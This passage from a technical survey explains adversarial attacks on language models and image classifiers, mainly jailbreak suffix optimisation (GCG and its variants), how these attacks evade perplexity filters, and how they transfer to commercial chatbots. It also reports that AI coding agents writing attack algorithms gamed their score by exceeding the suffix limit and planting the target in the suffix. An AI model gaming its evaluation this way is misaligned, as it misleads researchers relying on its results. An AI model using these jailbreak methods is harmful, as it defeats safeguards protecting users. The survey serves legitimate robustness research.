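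That low figure reflects strict limits on the search, and later attacks searched more thoroughly. TextFooler (Jin et al., 2019) deletes each word in turn to measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Starting with the most important words, it then tries near-synonyms, discarding those that change the part of speech or alter the sentence's meaning too much. BERT-Attack (Li et al., 2020) gets its candidates from a masked language model, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, so the replacements suit the whole sentence. Both are score-based black-box attacks.

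Guo and colleagues took a different route in 2021 and made the text continuous for the duration of the attack. Their method, GBDA, gives each position $i$ a probability $\pi_{iv}$ for every token $v$, and the model receives the weighted average of the token vectors, $\sum_v \pi_{iv} e_v$. The probabilities depend on adjustable numbers $\theta_{iv}$ through

$$\pi_{iv} = \frac{\exp\big((\theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\theta_{iu} + g_{iu})/T\big)},$$

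where $g_{iv}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $T$ is a temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, $\pi_i$ approaches a one-hot vector and the formula amounts to drawing a single token at random. At higher temperatures it is smooth, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust $\theta$. The attack draws real tokens at the end, which is where this kind of method tends to fail. A mixture of 60% one token and 40% another is a vector that no token has, and the loss can be low there but high at both tokens.

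### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the algorithm with which Zou and colleagues built their adversarial suffixes in 2023. It uses real tokens throughout. For a target string $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and a suffix $s$, it minimises

$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

the token-forcing loss, which is zero only if the model is certain to produce the target. The target can be any string, including random tokens. For a jailbreak, it is an opening sentence that agrees to the request and restates it, in the hope that a model that has started to comply will continue. Forcing only the first word would be easier, but a suffix could do that by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead.

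The search starts from an arbitrary suffix of 20 tokens and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position.
2. At each position, list the $k = 256$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries, which are the swaps with the largest estimated fall in loss.
3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current one by a single swap, with a random position and a random token from that position's list.
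4. Run the model on all 512 candidates to get their true losses.
5. Adopt the candidate with the lowest true loss.

Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds. The published algorithm keeps the best candidate from each round without comparing it with the current suffix, so the loss can rise if all the candidates are worse. In the earlier example of a 20-token suffix, the gradient narrows the 740,000 possible single-token swaps to 5,120, and the algorithm tests at most a tenth of those in each round.

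All of GCG's components came from earlier work. At each step, its closest predecessor, AutoPrompt, chooses one position and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. To make a single suffix work for many requests, GCG limits the size of each request's gradient, then adds up the gradients and losses. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones.

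### An example with four tokens

An example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows why step 4 is necessary. Each token has a vector of two numbers, and the suffix is a single token, currently A. Let the loss at a vector $(u, w)$ be $(u-1)^2 + (w-1)^2$. A real model's loss is much more complicated, but it is also curved, and the example relies only on that curvature. A's vector is $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is $(-2, -2)$.

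| Token | Vector | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss | Probability of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 13.5% |
| B | (3, 1) | −8 | −6 | 4 | 1.8% |
| C | (1, 0.5) | −3 | −1 | 0.25 | 77.9% |
| D | (−1, 0) | +2 | 4 | 5 | 0.7% |

The estimate for B is $3 \times (-2) + 1 \times (-2) = -8$, the largest predicted fall in the loss. But B lies well beyond the lowest point of the loss, so choosing it doubles the loss and makes the target much less likely. C is the best choice. The estimated losses for B and C are both below zero, which is impossible for the negative logarithm of a probability and shows that the slope no longer predicts the loss accurately at those distances. For this loss, the error in each estimate is exactly the squared length of the jump, 10 for B and 1.25 for C.

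An attack that relied only on the gradient would choose B. With $k = 2$, GCG would keep B and C, compute both true losses and choose C, provided its random batch included C. With $k = 1$, GCG would keep only B, so computing the true loss could not change the choice.

### Results from 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open-weight chat models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, the optimised tokens made up the whole prompt, and the attack had to make the model output a given string exactly. In another, they optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. PEZ, another method, optimises continuous vectors.

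| Method | Exact string: Vicuna | Exact string: Llama-2 | Shared suffix, new requests: Vicuna | Shared suffix, new requests: Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

The exact-string results are clearer evidence because nobody has to judge whether a reply counts as a success. The two continuous methods never succeeded, although each started from 16 random points and kept its best result. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 88% of the time and AutoPrompt 25%, which shows how much GCG gains by searching all positions at once.

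When GCG optimised a separate suffix for each request, it succeeded on 99% of requests for Vicuna but only 56% for Llama-2. A single shared suffix worked on 84% of new requests for Llama-2, so many of the individual failures probably occurred because the search didn't find a suffix that would have worked. Some of the shared suffixes also transferred to commercial models.

Plain GCG does much worse on some newer models. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, ran it on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. It succeeded on 49.4% of requests against Qwen2.5-3B, from 2024, and 5.0% against Qwen3-4B, from 2025.

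### Position, selection, breadth and predicted gradients

Recent variants change one part of GCG's basic loop. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, moved the optimised tokens to the front of the prompt. They tried 100 requests on each of five models with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B (60% to 45%), but less often on Mistral-7B (71% to 94%) and, by smaller margins, on the other three models.

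Trying each finished prefix at the end of the prompt as well as the start raised the attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B from 83% to 99%, though some of that gain may come from having a second attempt. In successful prefix attacks, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request, which complicates the common explanation that suffix attacks work by drawing the model's attention away from the request.

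Another variant, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), changes how the attack chooses candidates. GCG's dot product is large when a token's vector lies in the right direction, but also when it is merely far away. *TAO-Attack* first ranks tokens by the cosine of the angle between the proposed move and the downhill direction, and considers step length only among the best-aligned tokens. In the four-token example, this puts C first, with a cosine of 0.95 compared with 0.89 for B.

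The attack also uses a modified loss that discourages refusals after the target sentence. The complete attack reached a 100% success rate on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Mistral, while GCG reached 98%, 54% and 92%. An earlier variant called I-GCG also reached 100% on all three, so this test can't show which of the two is better.

GCG also follows a single suffix from start to finish, but the suffix with the lowest loss at one step may not lead to the best final suffix. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits the same total of 500 steps into ten runs of 30, then gives the four most promising suffixes another 50 each. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's single suffix worked on 43.7% of 200 test requests, and this change raised the share to 78.7%.

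Part of the improvement came from how the method picks a suffix. The loss on a request usually stays above zero even after the attack on it has succeeded, so easy requests still affect the average. Xiao and colleagues therefore also measured how many requests had a low loss and the average loss on the hardest ones. When they used these measures to decide which runs to continue but picked the final suffix by average loss alone, the success rate was only 55.0%.

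Ciosek and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state partway through a forward pass, and used it in place of the backward pass. The attack uses the predicted gradient only to propose candidates, then chooses between them by their true loss. This made the attack 1.5 to 3 times faster with little change in its success rate, which was 50.9% on Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 49.4% and 17.2% for exact gradients. An approximate gradient therefore seems to be enough when the attack checks every candidate. The map has to be fitted again for each new model, objective or type of prompt, so the method saves time overall only across many attacks.

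### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* (March 2026) automated the design of such variants. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, the code and results of 33 published methods and a program for scoring new ones. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote an optimiser, submitted it for evaluation and used the score to plan the next one. The agent wrote only the algorithms, which then searched for the suffixes. Every method had the same suffix length and compute budget.

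The main training task, which was unrelated to jailbreaks, was to optimise a 15-token suffix, with no other prompt, to make the model output ten tokens drawn at random. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a lower loss should indicate a better optimiser. The agent ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then to Gemma-7B as progress slowed.

For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 settings of each of the 25 best published methods. The lowest loss on Qwen-2.5-7B was 1.41. The agent beat this with its sixth version, and its 82nd version reached a loss about a tenth as large.

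The researchers then tested the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model is only supposed to process. Each of 50 tests combined an ordinary instruction with an injected text containing a 20-token suffix, and the attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked". The best agent-written method succeeded in 100% of the tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned baseline. The agent had never worked with this model or task, so it could not have tailored the algorithm to them. In a separate experiment, agent-written attacks outperformed the published methods against an open-weight safeguard model, which screens messages for another system.

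The winning algorithm, version 82, builds on a continuous relaxation called ADC, which gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. This reverses the 2023 results, in which GBDA and PEZ never produced an exact string. But on new random targets for Llama-2-7B, version 82 had an average loss of 4.49, worse than ordinary GCG (4.15) and tuned GCG (3.05).

*Claudini* describes most of the agent's progress as recombining known methods and tuning their settings. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library, and 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. The agents also found ways to lower the score without improving the attack. In the safeguard experiment, Claude eventually lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and restarted runs from the best earlier results. GPT-5.5, tested as an alternative agent, started the search with the ten-token target already inside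 the 15-token suffix. This gave a very low loss on random targets, but did worse than the tuned published methods against Meta-SecAlign.

The tuning results also cast doubt on some claims about newer variants. Tuning GCG's settings reduced its average loss over five models from 4.43 to 3.26, the same as that of a version of TAO-Attack without its jailbreak-specific parts. The researchers therefore want new attacks to be compared with tuned versions of old ones, and new defences to withstand at least this kind of automated search.

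### Cost and the meaning of success

GCG requires a lot of computation. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports that a standard run on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, which matches 500 steps, each with 512 candidate evaluations and one gradient computation per model. According to the paper, this is five to six orders of magnitude more than for attacks on images, where a few gradient computations can be enough.

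GCG's search still misses many successful attacks. Ciosek and colleagues also attacked the token vectors directly, which a user can't do by typing text. Ten steps of PGD succeeded on 35.6% of the requests that Qwen3-4B normally refused, compared with 5.0% for GCG on the full test set. The difference suggests that much of the model's apparent resistance to GCG comes from the difficulty of searching over tokens, so a better search could remove that protection.

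A low loss doesn't guarantee a successful jailbreak either, because GCG's loss covers only the target sentence and not the text that follows it. Xu and colleagues show some replies that begin with the target and then refuse, and others that promise something dangerous but provide something harmless. The refusal-phrase rule described earlier would count a reply of the second kind as a success if it contained none of the listed phrases. Xu and colleagues therefore had a language model check the replies, and Xiao and colleagues used a classifier made for the purpose.

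Such choices make success rates hard to compare. For GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zou and colleagues reported 56% with one suffix per request, Xu and colleagues 54%, Eddoubi and colleagues 40% and Ciosek and colleagues 17.2%. The different judges may not be the main reason for the spread, because other parts of the experiments also differed. Ciosek and colleagues also appended random suffixes and recorded an 8.1% success rate on the same model. Almost half of GCG's 17.2% might therefore have occurred without any optimisation.

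### The unusual look of optimised strings

Optimised suffixes usually look like gibberish, because nothing in the loss rewards fluent text. Perplexity measures this. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its logarithm is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

so it is high when a language model finds the tokens hard to predict. *Baseline Defenses* describes a filter that rejects any prompt with a perplexity above that of every unaltered request in Zou and colleagues' test set. It caught every prompt with a GCG suffix for four of five models and 99% for the fifth. A stricter version, which checks the text ten tokens at a time, caught them all. But this version also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, too many for a filter that simply blocks what it catches.

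An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss:

$$(1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the suffixes almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the stricter one. Larger values of $\alpha$ made the attack less effective than sending the request with no suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the stricter filter from 17% to 32%. These limits apply to the optimisers of 2023, and a stronger search might find suffixes that both succeed and pass the stricter filter.

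Text optimised to fool a model can still look natural. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple rules can detect the ungrammatical triggers of earlier work, and aims to generate natural ones for sentiment classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that fooled classifiers and looked natural to people.

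Readable adversarial prompts have sometimes been less effective against chat models than unreadable ones. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, AutoDAN, which evolves meaningful prompts with a genetic algorithm, succeeded 26% of the time on Llama-2, compared with 54% for GCG. On Vicuna and Mistral, it matched or beat GCG.

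## How far an attack built on one model works on another

The attacks described so far mostly need a model's weights, which the makers of commercial systems rarely publish. Without them, an attacker can build the attack on another model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target. How often this works depends on the two models, but the reported rate also depends on how the experimenters set up the test and what they count.

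### Measuring transfer

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, define a transfer rate for images. They take $m$ images that the surrogate $C_i$ and the target $C_j$ both label correctly, run an untargeted attack $A$ on the surrogate, and count how often the target mislabels the result:

$$t_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j(A_{C_i}(x_k, y_k)) \neq y_k\,\big].$$

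The bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't require the altered image to fool the surrogate. Suppose an attack on 100 images fools the surrogate on 50 of them, and fools the target on 20 of those 50 and no others. The transfer rate is 20% by this formula, but 40% if we count only the images that fooled the surrogate.

Measuring an attack's success rate only on images the target normally labels correctly keeps the target's ordinary mistakes out of the rate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, defines the rate without that restriction. One of its targets, an adversarially trained network, mislabelled 40.0% of images after a one-step attack, 39.7% after a ten-step attack and 40.6% after a ten-step attack with momentum. Because these rates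 are so similar, the network would probably mislabel most of those images without an attack. When the attack had to make this network produce a particular label, all but one of the methods succeeded on fewer than 1% of images.

Targeted attacks transfer to undefended networks much less often than untargeted ones. One method, BSR, shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while it computes gradients. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its untargeted version fooled a vision transformer on 54.3% of images. The targeted version got the transformer to output the chosen label on only 4.4%, even though it ran for 300 steps instead of 10.

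Transfer also depends on the size of the perturbation. On ImageNet, both groups allowed each pixel value to change by about 16/255, four times the limit at which white-box attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to zero. Transfer attacks need larger perturbations because only part of each perturbation helps against the target.

### Why attacks transfer

Let $g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image and $h$ the gradient of the target's loss. A fast gradient sign step built on the surrogate changes the target's loss by approximately

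$$\varepsilon \sum_i h_i \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i).$$

When the attack changes an input value, the target model's loss rises if the two models' gradients for that value have the same sign, and falls if they have opposite signs. The attack can therefore work even if the signs match only slightly more often than chance.

The linear classifier from the earlier example has 150,528 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.01. If an attack built on another model changed each input by 16/255, and every change pushed the classifier's score in the intended direction, the score would shift by about 94. If 52% of the changes push it in that direction and 48% push it the other way, the net shift is 4% of that, or 3.8, which is still enough to lower the confidence of a prediction from 95% to about 30%. With changes of 1/255, the same split shifts the score by only 0.24 and leaves the confidence at about 94%.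 Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how an attack that changes many values at once can work on a model that only weakly resembles the one it was built on.

Attacks are usually thought to transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar features. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) summarises the main work on images. Demontis and colleagues found that transfer depends on how similar the models' gradients are and how complex the models are. Ilyas and colleagues found that different models tend to learn the same "non-robust" features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse. An attack that reverses such a pattern should fool any model that relies on it.

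A surrogate's gradient also reflects features that the target doesn't share. Most methods for improving transfer average over several gradients, in the hope that these idiosyncratic parts will cancel and the shared part will remain. Momentum averages over the steps of the attack:

$$u_{t+1} = \mu u_t + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(u_{t+1})\big).$$

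Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values, and $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. A direction that appears at only one step has little effect on the path. Input augmentation computes the gradient on resized, shifted or otherwise altered copies of the image, which weakens directions that work only for one exact arrangement of pixels.

Ensemble attacks average over several surrogate models. If the model-specific parts of four models' gradients were independent and equally large, averaging would halve their size and leave the shared part unchanged. Models trained on the same images are unlikely to be that independent, so the benefit is usually smaller.

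### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are convolutional networks trained first on a larger image collection, as the transformers were. For each pair they used 1,000 images, ran the fast gradient sign method, PGD and a momentum attack, and reported the highest of the three rates. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

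| Surrogate | Target: ViT-L/16 | Target: BiT-152x4 | Target: ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.1% | 27.4% | 40.1% |
| BiT-50x1 | 8.4% | 24.9% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 18.8% | 24.4% | 86.7% |

Attacks transferred well between the two transformers and between the two ResNets. They transferred badly from convolutional networks to transformers, and rather better in the other direction. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture would therefore do better using a transformer as the surrogate than either convolutional network in this table.

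The difference between attention and convolution can't explain all of this. BiT-50x1 and ResNet-152 are both convolutional, yet attacks built on BiT-50x1 fooled ResNet-152 less than half as often as attacks built on ViT-B/16. Even the two BiT models shared few adversarial examples. Training data and other details of the models probably matter too, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Input resolution may also matter, since attacks built on the 512-pixel version of ViT-L/16 fooled the 224-pixel version only 43.4% of the time.

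Low transfer suggests a defence, which is to keep one model of each kind and choose between them at random for every input. Mahmood and colleagues show that a simple estimate of its benefit from transfer rates would be misleading, because an attacker with both models' weights can attack both at once. An attack on the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 fools that model every time and BiT-152x4 26.3% of the time. The average is 63.15%, so the pair would resist more than a third of attacks built only on ViT-L/16.

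Their self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) does this by following a blend of gradients:

$$G = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \frac{\partial L_k}{\partial x} + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \frac{\partial L_v}{\partial x},$$

where $K$ is the set of convolutional networks, $V$ is the set of transformers, and $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$ are weights that the attacker chooses. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The map $\phi_v$ combines a transformer's attention weights from all its layers and multiplies them by the image, so the blend gives more weight to pixels in regions that receive more attention. Each step then moves the image by the sign of $G$, as in PGD.

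SAGA succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet images and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images against the randomly chosen pair. It beat an attack that simply added the gradients, but that attack lacked both the adjustable weights and the attention map, so the comparison doesn't show how much the map contributes.

The pair did better against attackers without access to the weights. Under a black-box attack with 10,000 queries per image, its accuracy was 32.1 percentage points higher than a single model's on ImageNet and 66.5 points higher on CIFAR-10. In a transfer attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker had all the training images, labelled them by querying the defence, and trained a surrogate transformer on those labels. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Mahmood and colleagues also tried convolutional surrogates, which worked less well. An attacker who guessed that the defence had two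 parts could train a surrogate of each kind and run SAGA on both, which would be a harder test.

### Changing the backward pass through attention

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) proposes a method called Pay No Attention, which discards the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights and keeps the part that passes through the tokens' content. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats the attention weights $A$ as constants:

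$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial Z} = 0,$$

where $Z$ is the layer's input. In the earlier notation, the attack keeps the gradient $\sum_i a_{ij} g_i$ for each value $v_j$ and sets the gradient for every score $s_{ij}$ to zero. The resulting direction is less accurate for the surrogate, because moving the pixels really does change the attention weights. The paper's argument is that patterns of attention are highly specific to one model, so an attack that exploits them is less likely to work on another. Its companion method, PatchOut, changes only a random selection of patches at each step, so that the attack doesn't depend too much on one combination of patches.

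Token gradient regularisation, described by Wang and colleagues in 2023, keeps the gradient through attention but limits it. It scales down gradients inside the transformer and removes the most extreme token gradients after the attention and feed-forward blocks. Very large gradients on a few tokens may reflect quirks of the surrogate, and they could determine most of the update if they were not removed.

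### Which improvements hold up under equal testing

Papers proposing new transfer attacks often show them beating older methods, but may not compare them with the strongest ones available. Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark tests untargeted methods on the same 1,000 images, with the same perturbation size and number of steps. The table gives the share of images that each attack made the networks mislabel. The last column averages the results for four undefended transformers, including the ViT in the column before it.

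| Attack | ResNet-50 (a surrogate) | ViT | Average of four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 22.8% |
| Momentum, with resized and padded copies | 98.7% | 27.5% | 40.5% |
| Momentum, with gradients from nearby points (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 31.9% | 46.7% |
| Momentum, four convolutional surrogates | 99.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% |
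| Search for flat regions of high loss (MEF) | 99.3% | 68.4% | 81.6% |
| Random changes combined with image transformations (OPS) | 99.8% | 90.6% | 94.8% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on the surrogate but made the attack transfer less often, which fits the idea that a long attack on one model relies on quirks of that model. Adding momentum reversed the drop in transfer, and averaging over altered copies of the image, nearby points or several models improved transfer further. MEF searches for an image where nearby images also have high loss, so that a small difference between the surrogate and the target is less likely to undo the attack.

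Some later methods improved little, if at all, on earlier ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, two gradient methods newer than VMI-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9% over all the benchmark's networks, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM and 38.3% for plain momentum. Wang and colleagues found similar cases among the augmentation methods, and attribute this to comparisons with weak baselines in published papers.

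Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation, because an attack that averages over copies needs several gradients per step. The benchmark paper recommends that future papers report the amount of computation used, and some of the largest gains in the table probably depend on the extra gradients. The ranking is also specific to untargeted attacks. When the attack had to make ViT output a chosen label, OPS succeeded on only 13.0% of images, while L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to combine, succeeded on 41.5%.

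The benchmark used ViT as the surrogate for methods designed for transformers. The combination of Pay No Attention and PatchOut fooled the seven other undefended networks 58.8% of the time on average, and token gradient regularisation did so 68.8% of the time. LL2S, a newer method that randomly alters the attention heads and tokens inside the surrogate, reached 85.0%. The benchmark doesn't include a plain momentum attack on ViT, so these results don't show how much any of the changes to the backward pass helps.

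### The 2023 suffixes on commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues used the same idea of averaging when they built GCG suffixes to transfer. They optimised a suffix on 25 requests and two models at once, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. They made two such suffixes, and a third with two Guanaco models added. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests:

| What the attacker sends | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 2 |
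|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 1.8% |
| Any of the suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

The paper's overview gives the often-quoted rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which are slightly higher than in these detailed results. Its rates for PaLM-2 (66%) and Claude 2 (2.1%) are the same. The high figures allow several attempts per request, since the last row counts a success if any of the three suffixes worked, or a fourth made by joining them. PaLM-2's replies also varied at random, and the test counted a success if any of eight replies complied, so each request had up to 32 chances. A single suffix worked on fewer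 than half the requests for every model in the table.

The transfer was still remarkable, because the researchers had optimised the suffixes on much smaller models with different vocabularies. Shared training data may partly explain this, since Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT and may have learned some of the same features as GPT-3.5. As with image attacks, the suffixes' success on other models rose during the first half of the optimisation and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse.

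### Later failures to find transferable suffixes

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the claim more widely, on 13 open models, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used the same three sets of surrogates as Zou and colleagues, but optimised three suffixes on each set to see how much the result varied between runs. They used the Llama-Guard classifier to judge the replies. They then subtracted the success rate without the suffix from the rate with it, so that requests a model would have answered anyway didn't count as successes for the attack.

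They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used to optimise them, which should have made success easier. Some sets of suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat or Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-β. These three models had been trained with preference optimisation, which adjusts a model towards replies that people or another model prefer over alternatives. The models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example replies were more vulnerable, although OpenChat-3.5-7B also resisted despite having had no safety-focused preference optimisation.

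Using the more resistant models as surrogates didn't solve the problem of poor transfer. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. Three suffixes optimised directly on the larger model raised the attack success rate there by an average of only 4 percentage points. A failure to transfer may therefore mean that the search found no suffix that worked well even on the surrogate.

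Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put limited weight on both results because OpenAI could have blocked such suffixes after 2023, and a commercial service may filter messages before they reach the model. They claim only that GCG doesn't find transferable suffixes reliably, not that such suffixes are impossible. Their results are compatible with those of Zou and colleagues, because a few suffixes can work on some commercial models without giving an attacker a dependable method for other models.

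### How universal suffixes take over attention

Transfer between requests is easier to study than transfer between models, because researchers can follow what a suffix does inside a single network. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and then tried each one on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. They call this share a suffix's universality.

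Chat software adds fixed template tokens around each message, and a few of these come between the user's text and the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from these last template tokens to the attack's suffix, which consistently made the attacks fail. Blocking attention to the suffix from later parts of the reply did so only occasionally. When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model's reply, blocking attention from the template tokens still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so the attacks had not failed only because the model could no longer produce that opening.

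They also tested whether the connection was enough on its own, using 300 pairs of attacks. Both attacks in a pair made the same request, but only one had succeeded. When they copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

To measure the suffix's influence, they split the attention output at the last template token into the vectors contributed by each earlier token. If $Y_i$ is token $i$'s contribution in a layer and $Y$ is the sum of all contributions, the dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

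$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\|Y\|_2^2}.$$

Suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the rest of the prompt contributes $(1, -1)$. The total is $(4, 0)$, so the suffix scores $12/16 = 0.75$ and the rest of the prompt scores 0.25. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including jailbreaks written by hand, while the request's score fell sharply.

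Among 350 suffixes, the more universal ones tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves much of the variation between suffixes unexplained. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose the layer using one set of requests and found similar values with another, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the result. The relationship also appeared among only the attempts that the model refused, which makes it less likely that the scores were high merely because the attacks succeeded.

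Two interventions support the idea that suffixes work partly through their influence on the template tokens. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix raised average universality from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weakening the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the template tokens reduced attack success from about 60% to between 9% and 24% on the three models, while scores on ordinary tests fell by about 2 percentage points or less. Attackers who knew about this defence could optimise against it, but the experiment didn't test this.

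This mechanism may be particular to suffixes, given what Eddoubi and colleagues found about attention in prefix attacks.

### How far a suffix pushes the model from refusing

Ball and colleagues studied how a suffix shifts the model's internal state. They used the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. It is the average of the model's activations (the numbers a layer passes on) at the last token of harmful requests, minus the same average for harmless requests. Adding this vector to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

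If $a$ is the activation vector for a request alone, $a'$ the vector with a suffix added and $v$ the refusal direction, the suffix's push is

$$\Delta = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v.$$

For example, with $v = (1, 0)$, a suffix that moves the activations from $(4, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$ has a push of 3. It also moves them by 2 at right angles to the refusal direction, which Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift.

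One study generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on four models and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the odds of success, accounting for some requests and some suffixes being more successful in general.

Attacks with a larger push succeeded more often on all four models. With the other features held at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen-2.5-3B and by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B. Requests that began further along the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the models. The orthogonal shift had smaller effects, positive on two models and negative on the other two. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained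 less than 5% of the variation.

The push partly describes success itself, because it measures how close the model is to refusing just before it replies, and success is largely a matter of the model not refusing. Computing the push requires running the suffix on the request in question, so an attacker without access to the target can't use it to predict which suffix will transfer.

Ball and colleagues modified GCG, an attack that searches for suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests. Using Llama-3.2-1B, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards suffixes for pushing the model's activations further from the direction associated with refusal. Across 40,000 combinations of requests and suffixes, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best setting, but strong rewards lowered it below the original rate. In a smaller test, rewarding shifts orthogonal to the refusal direction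 raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65%. These gains were in the expected direction, but most suffixes still failed.

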